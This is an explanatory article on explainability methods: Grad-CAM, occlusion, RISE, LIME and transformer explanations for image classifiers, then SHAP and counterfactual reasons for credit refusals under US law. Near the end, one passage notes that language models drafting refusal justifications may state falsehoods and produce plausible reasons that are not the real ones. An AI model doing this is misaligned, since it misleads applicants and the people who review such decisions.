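Each category has its own weights and therefore its own map. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below it. The maps could also locate objects, even though the training labels only named what was in each picture. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest area of the map above a set brightness and tested the boxes on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses allowed per image, their method failed to name and locate the object in 37.1% of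 cases. Of two networks trained on hand-drawn boxes, an older one failed in 34.2% of cases and a newer one, from the same family as theirs, failed in 26.7%.

The method works only on networks with this simple ending. Any other classifier has to be rebuilt and retrained first, and the new version is often slightly less accurate. In VGG, a popular network, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. In AlexNet, another popular network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and Zhou and colleagues had to add two convolutional layers to recover most of the loss. The explanation also describes the rebuilt network, so it does not explain a decision that the original network made.

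### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the restriction by replacing the fixed weights with gradients. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of the numbers used to compute it rose slightly. Training a network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for any layer. The method's full name is gradient-weighted class activation mapping.

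Suppose a tiny network classifies a photograph with a dog in the top left corner and a cat along the bottom. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps, each 2 by 2 cells. A₁ is 4, 0 / 0, 0, where the slash separates the top row from the bottom one, so its pattern, perhaps a snout, appears at the top left. A₂ is 0, 0 / 2, 6, so its pattern, perhaps striped fur, appears along the bottom, most strongly on the right.

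The first step is to choose a category, such as "dog", and take its score *y*. Selvaraju and colleagues use the raw score, before the network converts it into a probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the one for "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, and using it would mix the two categories.

Next comes the weight of each feature map. The software computes the gradient of *y* for every cell and averages the results over the map's Z cells:

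aₖ = (1 / Z) × Σ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

If the four gradients for A₁ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is their average, 0.5. Suppose the weight of A₂ is −0.25, which means that more striped fur would lower the score for "dog". Averaging treats each map as a detector for one pattern that counts the same wherever it appears. This is a simplification, since the gradient is 0.8 in the cell containing the snout and lower in the others.

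The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative cell to zero. Engineers call the last operation ReLU:

L = ReLU(a₁ × A₁ + a₂ × A₂ + …)

| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A₁ | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Weight of A₂ | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 2, 0 / −0.5, −1.5 | −0.4, 0 / 1, 3 |
| Negatives set to zero | 2, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 3 |

The same photograph thus yields two heat maps, one marking the top left for "dog" and one marking the bottom for "cat". Both use the same feature maps with different weights.

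Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and blends the colours between neighbouring cells. In VGG-16, the version of VGG that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines of a typical heat map come from this blending, not from the network tracing the edges of objects.

Grad-CAM matches the older method wherever both apply. In a network built as Zhou and colleagues proposed, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, which equals the map's weight up to a constant factor, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. In other networks, the gradients vary between cells and between images, and they describe only the effect of small changes, so Grad-CAM's weights are an approximation.

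### What happens to the negative values

A negative cell marks a place where the patterns count against the category. In the dog's map, the two negative cells lie on the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative cells because they want to show what supports the category, and negative cells probably belong to other objects. They tested this choice by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, with one guess per image. Keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

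Better boxes do not mean that the map explains the score more fully, though. If the example network were of Zhou's type, the score for "dog" would be 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and for "cat" −0.4 + 1 + 3 = 3.6. The evidence for a dog exactly cancels the evidence against one, but the heat map for "dog" shows only a clear mark at the top left. Software also usually rescales each map to give its highest value the strongest colour, so the dog's 2 looks as red as the cat's 3.

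This can produce convincing maps even for categories to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probabilities for the two animals fell almost to zero, but their heat maps still marked the right places. They present this as evidence that the method is robust. It also means that a clear map for a category is not evidence that the network gives that category a high probability.

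Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers the negative evidence. The reversed map for "dog" is 0, 0 / 0.5, 1.5, which marks the cat as the region that lowers the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation because removing the cat would raise the network's confidence in "dog". Unlike the counterfactuals for loan applicants, it does not show how much would have to change.

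### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with class activation mapping on the ImageNet location task, where a guess counts only if both the category and the box are right. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 failed in 56.51% of cases, and class activation mapping on a rebuilt VGG-16 failed in 57.20%. With five guesses, class activation mapping did slightly better. The rebuilt network got the category wrong more often. Among the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM found the object in about 62% and class activation mapping in about 64%. These results give little evidence that Grad-CAM draws more accurate maps, so its advantage is that it doesn't require changing the classifier.

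The two human studies used a sharper variant called Guided Grad-CAM. It multiplies the coarse heat map by the output of guided backpropagation, a technique that traces a score back to individual pixels. Guided backpropagation shows details such as a cat's stripes, but by itself it gives almost the same picture for every category.

In the first study, 43 online workers looked at visualisations made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two each visualisation depicted. Nine people rated each of the 90 combinations of image and category. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is large, but guessing would be right about half the time, so the maps often left people unsure what they were seeing.

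The second study tested whether people could recognise the better of two classifiers. VGG-16 was known to be more accurate than AlexNet, and the researchers kept only images that both had classified correctly, so the outputs did not reveal which was better. Another 54 workers saw one visualisation from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ratings favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the effect was present without Grad-CAM. In this one comparison, the better network tended to produce more convincing pictures, but the result does not show that people can tell when a given output is wrong.

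Selvaraju and colleagues also checked the maps against how the classifier's output changes when parts of the image are covered. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was higher than for the other methods they tested, but still low.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 relevant results for each word from an image search engine. The classifier did well on further images from the same search engine, but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

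The heat maps marked people's faces and hairstyles. The network also labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images in each category the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the new maps marked a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

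The heat maps led the researchers to the problem but could not establish it by themselves. A mark on a face could equally mean that the classifier was using gender, age, glasses or a smile. The pattern of mistakes and the count of the training images showed that gender was the likely explanation, and the improvement after retraining supported it. Someone who had thought to compare error rates for men and women could have found the same fault without a heat map, but a heat map is useful for suggesting what to check.

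The corrected network may have a milder version of the same problem. Short sleeves are a better clue that someone is a nurse than a woman's face is, but wearing them doesn't make someone a nurse, and the classifier could still make mistakes at a hospital with a different uniform.

### Later versions

Researchers have since produced many variations, most of which change how the weights are computed. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on these methods and conclude that no weighting rule is faithful, detailed, quick to compute and applicable to any model all at once. A variation with a new name is also not always a new method. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) reports that Grad-CAM often fails to locate objects properly when a picture contains several of the same kind, and proposes a more complicated weighting. Lerma and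 Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, showed that ordinary Grad-CAM produces practically the same maps if one ignores the negative gradients.

A more fundamental change is to explain the difference between two categories' scores instead of a single score, as a method called Finer-CAM does. Suppose a network distinguishes two similar birds. Its feature map for feathers has a weight of 0.5 for both species, while its map for a hooked beak has a weight of 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If both patterns are equally pronounced, an ordinary heat map for the first species marks the feathers most strongly, although they don't help to tell the two birds apart. With Finer-CAM, the feathers get a weight of zero and the beak 0.3, so only the beak is marked. Eshghi and colleagues report that this locates distinguishing features better, as long as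 the user picks a close competitor for the comparison. Similarly, the applicant's income counted for or against her depending on the comparison.

### Methods that work from the outside

Grad-CAM requires access to the network's feature maps and gradients, which customers and outside auditors rarely have. Other methods require only the ability to submit images and read the scores.

The simplest method is to cover part of the picture and see how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the right breed fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, but the score depended most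 on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't prove that a feature matters to the score, which is why Grad-CAM needs the weights.

The heat map depends on the size of the square used to cover parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Covering one place at a time can also miss parts of the image that matter. If a photograph contains two sheep and either would be enough for the label "sheep", hiding one at a time may barely change the score, so the map may show both as unimportant.

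Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE, which reduces this problem by hiding many places at once. The software divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 squares, hides each square with a probability of one half, softens the edges and runs the classifier on what is left. After repeating this thousands of times, it gives each pixel the average score from the runs in which that pixel was visible. For an image divided into just two halves, the score might be 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the left, 0.1 with only the right and 0 with neither. The left half then gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 and the right half gets (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, so the left mattered more.

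Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to find out why a classifier had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. RISE needed 4,000 runs of the classifier per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for a deeper network, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Even 8,000 masks are a tiny sample of the more than 500 trillion possible on a 7 by 7 grid, so the maps can be noisy.

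LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the software greys out random selections of segments, records the classifier's scores and fits a simple formula to the results. In this formula, each segment adds or subtracts a fixed number of points when it is visible. Altered pictures closer to the original count for more in the fitting, because the formula only has to describe the classifier's behaviour near that picture. The explanation shows the segments with the most points. For a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, the classifier's first guess was "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

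LIME can also reveal a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled animals by whether there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed 27 people ten of its outputs, including two mistakes, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The same people answered both times, so some may have looked harder the second time. The flaw was also easy to see, because snow forms large segments that everyone recognises.

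All these methods share the weakness that a partly covered picture is not a normal photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. The score then reflects the shape of the covering as well as the object underneath.

### What changes with vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from all the tokens, in proportions the network computes for each image. The standard design adds an extra token that belongs to no patch, and the network determines the image's category from this token.

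Occlusion, RISE and LIME work unchanged on a vision transformer because they only use its inputs and outputs. Grad-CAM is harder to apply because a transformer has no feature maps. The software can arrange the tokens in a grid, since each one started as an image patch with a known position. But after several layers of mixing, the token from the top left corner also contains information from the rest of the image.

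The person making the map therefore has to decide what should stand in for the feature maps, which layer to use and how to compute the weights. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the possible stand-ins, which include the tokens at several points within each layer and the attention proportions themselves. For one standard model, they count well over 100 plausible combinations of these choices. They tried many of them on a single photograph of a terrier, which the model had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, others marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Certain maps from the final layer were nearly blank because the network takes its answer from the extra token, so the patch tokens at that point no longer affect the score.

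Readers cannot reproduce a vision transformer's heat map if they are told only that it was made with Grad-CAM, and an author could pick whichever version looks best. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified how they had adapted the method or cited earlier work for the adaptation, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The papers came from a small group of publishers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Some authors do give the necessary details. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) names the layer and block used to make its maps of liver scans, and averages the maps from five separately trained versions of the model.

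Some methods are designed for transformers. Attention proportions alone are not a reliable explanation, because they describe how information moves between tokens, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start from the output and pass its relevance backwards through the network, including the connections that bypass a layer, keeping the total the same. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reproduces examples in which Grad-CAM marks both of two dogs when the category applies to only one, while this method marks the right dog. The examples come from Chefer and colleagues, so they may show the method at its best.

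### Which methods people use in 2025 and 2026

Reviews of medical imaging give the clearest counts of which explanation methods researchers use, and Grad-CAM is the most common. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 studies, 35 of them dated 2025 or 2026. Of those 35, 21 used Grad-CAM, one used LIME, one used occlusion and none used RISE. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM or one of its relatives. The share is lower in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, where 31 of 127 studies used Grad-CAM and one used LIME, mainly because 80 offered no explanation.

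Grad-CAM is probably popular in large part because it is convenient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that it works with existing networks without modification, adds little computation and produces maps that pathologists can inspect by eye. It also warns that the maps may highlight background or imaging artefacts, and that users must choose the layer carefully. The method's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) found that only 193 of 371 studies had validated their explanations, and 10 of those relied on quantitative measures.

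### Where, but not what or why

Even a heat map that marks exactly the right region shows only where something mattered, and the reader has to guess what it was. This is easy for the wolf classifier, because the marked area contains only snow, but much harder when the marked area is the object itself. If a map for pneumonia covers the lungs on an X-ray, the classifier may have responded to signs of the disease or to a texture that one hospital's scanner leaves across the whole image. The map could look the same in both cases. Heat maps are therefore better at exposing shortcuts in the background than shortcuts that overlap with the object.

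Some features have no specific location in an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because they have a brownish tint. Greying out segments cannot explain the label, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

A heat map also does not show why a region had the effect it did. The maps marked the nurses' faces, but the researchers had to look at the training images to learn that 93% of the nurses in them were women.

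These gaps matter if a right to explanation covers how a controller used a person's data, as the CJEU's press release suggests. Suppose a bank's software rejects a customer because her face does not match her identity photo, and she receives a heat map with a red mark over her left eye. The map shows her which part of the picture counted, but not whether the problem was a shadow, her glasses or a scar, so she cannot tell whether a new photograph would help.

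## How are reasons worked out for a score about a person?

A score about a person usually comes from facts that already have names, such as income, debt and missed payments, so an explanation can list the ones that counted. A heat map cannot do this. It is harder to choose which facts to list and to work out how much each one mattered when their effects depend on each other.

Lenders in the United States have had to make this choice since the 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

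### The American refusal notice

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the act, requires the reasons to be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

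The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but considers more than four "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".

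Beyond that, the notice can be very brief. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If software and a loan officer both assess the application, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to see a credit score that the lender used and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, but listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

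The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The other uses the average for all applicants instead. In the earlier points table, the woman had 60 points for income, 15 for years in her job and −15 for a missed payment. If applicants who narrowly passed averaged 75, 18 and −3, she fell short by 15, 3 and 12 points, so the principal reasons would be her income and her payment record.

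### What remains of the guidance on complex models

The comparison is easy for a points table because each factor has its own points. The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) dealt with models so complex that the lenders using them struggle to identify any reasons. The agency took the position that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own method, and it could not use a complex model if doing so prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender relying on them would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for some models.

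According to the circular, Congress wanted the notices because lenders who know they must explain their decisions have less room to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

A second circular, issued in 2023, covered vague reasons. According to the text reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, a lender breaks the law if the reasons it gives are too broad for the applicant to learn what specifically led to the refusal. The circular also covered data not usually found in credit files or application forms.

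Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, an American non-profit, notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency generally withdrew the documents because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and that it did not dispute their content. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

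The act, Regulation B and the official commentary, on which the 2022 circular relied, still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and the provisions the circular quoted make no exception for complex models. A lender arguing for such an exception in court would no longer face a current CFPB position against it. Consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents, as an NCLC article (2025) explains.

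The CFPB has also amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists three principal changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. But one affects what an applicant can do with a notice, because it removes the provisions supporting liability for disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without any intent to discriminate. An applicant who learns that a neutral-looking factor works mainly against such a group now has a weaker claim under federal credit law.

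Colorado's law on automated decisions will go further than the federal notice by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### Dividing a refusal between two causes

In many models, one fact changes the effect of another. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, each either high or low, and the pass mark is 58. The scores are:

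| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 60 |
| Low income | 50 | 30 |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, so she scores 30 and the lender refuses her. High debt lowers the score by 10 points for a person with a high income, but by 20 for a person with a low income. The lender therefore has no single number of points for debt to compare with an average.

The most common way to work out the reasons for a score is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games with several players. Computer scientists now use it for models, mostly through SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. The calculation starts from a baseline for comparison and changes one fact at a time until all the facts match the applicant's.

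The baseline is the person with a high income and low debt, who scores 70. If income changes first, the score falls from 70 to 50, and the change in debt then lowers it to 30, so each change accounts for 20 points. If debt changes first, the score falls from 70 to 60, and the change in income then lowers it to 30, so debt accounts for 10 points and income for 30.

Neither order is more correct than the other, so the method averages them:

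Income: (−20 − 30) / 2 = −25

Debt: (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15

The two values add up to −40, the change in the score from 70 to 30. Low income alone would lower the score by 20 points and high debt alone by 10, and the combination lowers it by another 10. The Shapley value splits those last 10 points equally between income and debt, even if a person might think one of them is more responsible.

The same rule applies to models with more features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature switches from the baseline to the applicant's value, taken over every order in which the features can be switched. Ten features can be switched in 3,628,800 orders, but these involve only 1,024 combinations of baseline and applicant values, which a computer can handle. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so software often estimates Shapley values from a sample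 or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### How the baseline changes the reasons

SHAP normally uses the average score of a group of people as its baseline instead of one person's score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe the result as a sum:

score = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + average score

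Here each Φ is the value for one feature. In the version of SHAP they discuss, which is the common one, the calculation amounts to comparing the applicant with each member of the group separately and averaging the answers. Who is in the group can therefore matter a great deal:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best applicants (high income, low debt) | 70 | −25 | −15 |
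| Applicants who narrowly pass (high income, high debt) | 60 | −30 | 0 |
| All applicants, if the four groups are equally large | 52.5 | −13.75 | −8.75 |
| All applicants, if most have a low income and low debt | 49 | −5.5 | −13.5 |

In the second row, debt is no longer a reason because the people who narrowly pass have as much debt as she does. The last row assumes that 60% of applicants have a low income and low debt, 20% have a low income and high debt, and 10% are in each of the two high-income groups. Most people she is compared with are as poor as she is but owe less, so debt becomes the main reason. The model, the applicant and her score of 30 are the same in every row.

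The two methods in the CFPB's commentary use different baselines. One compares the applicant with applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. The commentary does not address whether lenders may use Shapley values for these comparisons. If they may, one lender could truthfully give income as the only reason while another with an identical model put debt first. An applicant who does not know the baseline cannot tell why the two notices differ. A lender could also hide an awkward factor through its choice of baseline, without manipulating the attributions in more deliberate ways.

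### LIME on a table of facts

LIME works on a row of data much as it does on an image, but the software changes the applicant's values instead of greying out segments. As with images, versions that more closely resemble the original count for more. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls the resulting formula a surrogate, a simpler model built around the complicated one.

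If the software counts all four possible applicants in the example equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 32.5, adds 25 points for a high income and adds 15 for low debt. It is wrong by 2.5 points for every applicant, because a formula that only adds points cannot reproduce the way income and debt interact. If the software instead leaves out the version in which both facts change, because it resembles her least, the formula starts at 30, adds 30 for a high income and adds 20 for low debt. This formula gives the correct score for her and for either change alone, but gives 80 instead of 70 if both change.

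Somebody has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, so LIME has its own version of the baseline problem. It also picks the altered versions at random, so two runs can give different answers for the same person. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave LIME the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, and SHAP a 4. These marks are only a rough guide, because the researchers took them from comparisons in earlier literature, revising first drafts from ChatGPT, and did not run the methods side by side.

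### Asking what would have changed the result

The counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed does not divide up the score at all. The software looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have produced a pass. If *x* is the applicant, *x′* an altered version of her and *f* the model, the task is:

make the distance between *x* and *x′* as small as possible, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 58

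Raising the applicant's income alone gives a score of 60, which passes, but clearing her debt alone gives 50, which is still a refusal. Changing both gives 70. The smallest change that gets her the loan is the higher income, so the explanation is that she would have got the loan if her income had been high.

An applicant who had received the Shapley values might instead conclude, wrongly, that a better-paid job would not be enough. Since low income lowered her score by 25 points, she might expect a high income to add 25 and bring her to 55, which is below the pass mark. But the value of −25 is an average of two effects, a loss of 20 points for people with low debt and 30 for people with high debt. She has high debt, so a higher income would add the full 30. The first LIME formula would mislead her in the same way, since it predicts 32.5 + 25 = 57.5, half a point below the pass mark.

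The Shapley values correctly divide the gap between her score and the baseline, but they don't necessarily show what would happen if she changed one thing. They do when a model is additive, meaning that each fact adds or subtracts its own points regardless of the others, as in the points table.

Counterfactuals can also leave out relevant facts. The answer about income does not mention debt, although debt lowered her score and a lender in the United States might have to report it. The answer is also little use to someone who cannot earn more. Górski gives the example of a model that would have approved a person aged 50 or younger, which does not help a 55-year-old. He contrasts this with advice to cancel some credit cards. Software can be set to keep age fixed, but someone has to decide which facts a person can change and how to compare, say, £5,000 of income with two years in a job. Sovrano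 and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on such decisions. They also gave DiCE, a widely used program for finding counterfactuals, a 1 for stability, partly because it starts its search from random points.

Attributions and counterfactuals therefore suit different legal demands, and some demands require neither:

| What the law asks for | What can supply it | What the applicant would learn |
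|---|---|---|
| The principal reasons for the refusal (US Regulation B) | An attribution with a baseline the lender can defend | Her income and, with most baselines, her debt |
| How far a change in her data would have led to a different result (the CJEU's suggestion for credit profiles) | A counterfactual | A high income would have been enough, but clearing her debt alone would not |
| The data behind the refusal, with a chance to correct it (Colorado) | A record of the inputs | The income and debt figures that the lender used |
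| The logic of the automated assessment and its effect on the decision (EU Consumer Credit Directive) | A plain description of the scoring, together with her own result | Debt counts more heavily against people with low incomes, and her score of 30 was below the pass mark of 58 |

### Advice that expires

The woman who moved to a new employer for a higher salary lost the loan because she no longer had her years of service. Günther and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also fail simply because time passes.

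In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she can apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still work when she is two years older and earns more, and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt. Both assumptions are reasonable, but either could be false for a complex model such as a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The bank's advice could be accurate for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000 and still be wrong for her when she reapplies at 34.

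Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an Explanation Card, a short text setting out what the recipient can and cannot conclude. For each fact about the applicant, the lender computes the range within which the advice still leads to a pass, then puts the ranges into words. Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. According to the card, an applicant without savings will pass by opening a savings account and putting at least 100 Deutschmarks in it, as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a current account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants might. The card also states that the same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

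The warning is useful because few applicants would guess that opening a current account could lose them the loan. It also lets them challenge the rule, which the bank might find hard to defend. For the applicant with 30 points, a card could state that a high income would be enough whether her debt stayed high or fell.

The researchers also prove that a counterfactual gives people reliable information about the model's behaviour if and only if it holds throughout some range, either around the suggested result or around the applicant's present data. That range may be too small to be useful, so the card has to state its size.

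Their card for SHAP deals with the mistake of treating an attribution as a forecast. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients aged 53 have values around zero, so the doctor concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. The researchers show a case in which the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a chart of the values for age doesn't show.

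To reveal the problem, the card takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies the age of each one and shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart as a forecast for similar patients only if the two are close together. In the loan example, this check would show that a high income adds between 20 and 30 points. The applicant's score would then be between 50 and 60, a range that includes the pass mark of 58, so she would know that the attribution cannot tell her whether she would pass. She would need the counterfactual to learn that her score would be 60.

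The cards shift interpretation from the applicant to the lender, which has the model and can run the tests. They do not simplify a complicated model, and some will consist mostly of warnings. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is fairly technical. The ranges apply only to the current model. If the lender retrained it before the applicant returned, it would have to honour the old card or admit that the advice no longer holds.

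### Do people need a justification instead?

Górski makes the more basic objection that technical explanations given to consumers are often a "regulatory fiction", which lets a bank comply on paper while the customer learns nothing they can use. The tools that produce these explanations were made for developers looking for faults in a model. A factor's overall weight can also mislead, because a model may give income half the weight across all applicants while credit history decides a particular case.

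Górski compares a credit decision to a court judgment. The parties expect the judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument leading from one to the other, not to describe how the judge's neurons fired or mind wandered during the hearing. Philosophers call the reasons that support a conclusion the context of justification, and the way someone arrived at it the context of discovery. A court that consults an expert cannot justify its judgment merely by stating that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to justify a credit decision merely by citing a score.

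For the applicant with 30 points, a justification might explain that repayments on her debts would leave too little of her income for a new loan, so the bank's lending policy and its legal duty to check affordability required it to refuse. She could dispute this by showing that the bank had counted a debt twice, or that the policy did not apply to her. A list of point contributions such as "income −25, debt −15" is harder to dispute. EU credit law gives such objections some support because it requires lenders to use only financial information that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate.

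The claim that technical explanations confuse people is broader than the evidence for it. Górski cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers did not know what to make of the output of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, partly because it was text with some passages highlighted. Those studies do not show that a refused borrower would be confused by a sentence stating the income she would have needed. Górski says that counterfactuals and advice about what to change are meant to give people something they can act on, so his criticism applies more to weights and formulas than to these kinds of explanation.

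A justification can also be convincing but untrue. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, the bank could still write a plausible paragraph about her debts. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools. He recognises that they may state false information as fact, and proposes adding expert-written rules to constrain them. Using language models this way would make it easy to produce a polished paragraph for any refusal, whether or not it gave the real reasons.

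American law takes almost the opposite approach. In its "age of automobile" example, the lender must name the factor that counted, even if it sounds like a poor reason, but does not have to defend it. The applicant learns from the notice what the lender would have to justify, but doesn't get the justification. Górski's broader reading of the right to explanation would give her both the technical and legal reasons. For that to work, the lender must check its justification against what the model actually did, so it needs an accurate technical explanation even if the applicant never sees it.

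## Do these explanations show what the model actually used?

It is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful because, for most models, nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Engineers make a heat map of an X-ray, for example, because they don't already know which parts of the image the neural network used.

People often check whether an explanation looks sensible rather than whether it shows what the model used. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heat maps of images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, and in 93% of cases the marks lay at least partly on the lungs or chest. In 9% they saw marks that seemed to come from artefacts in the image. A map that looks reasonable to clinicians can still be wrong about what the classifier used.

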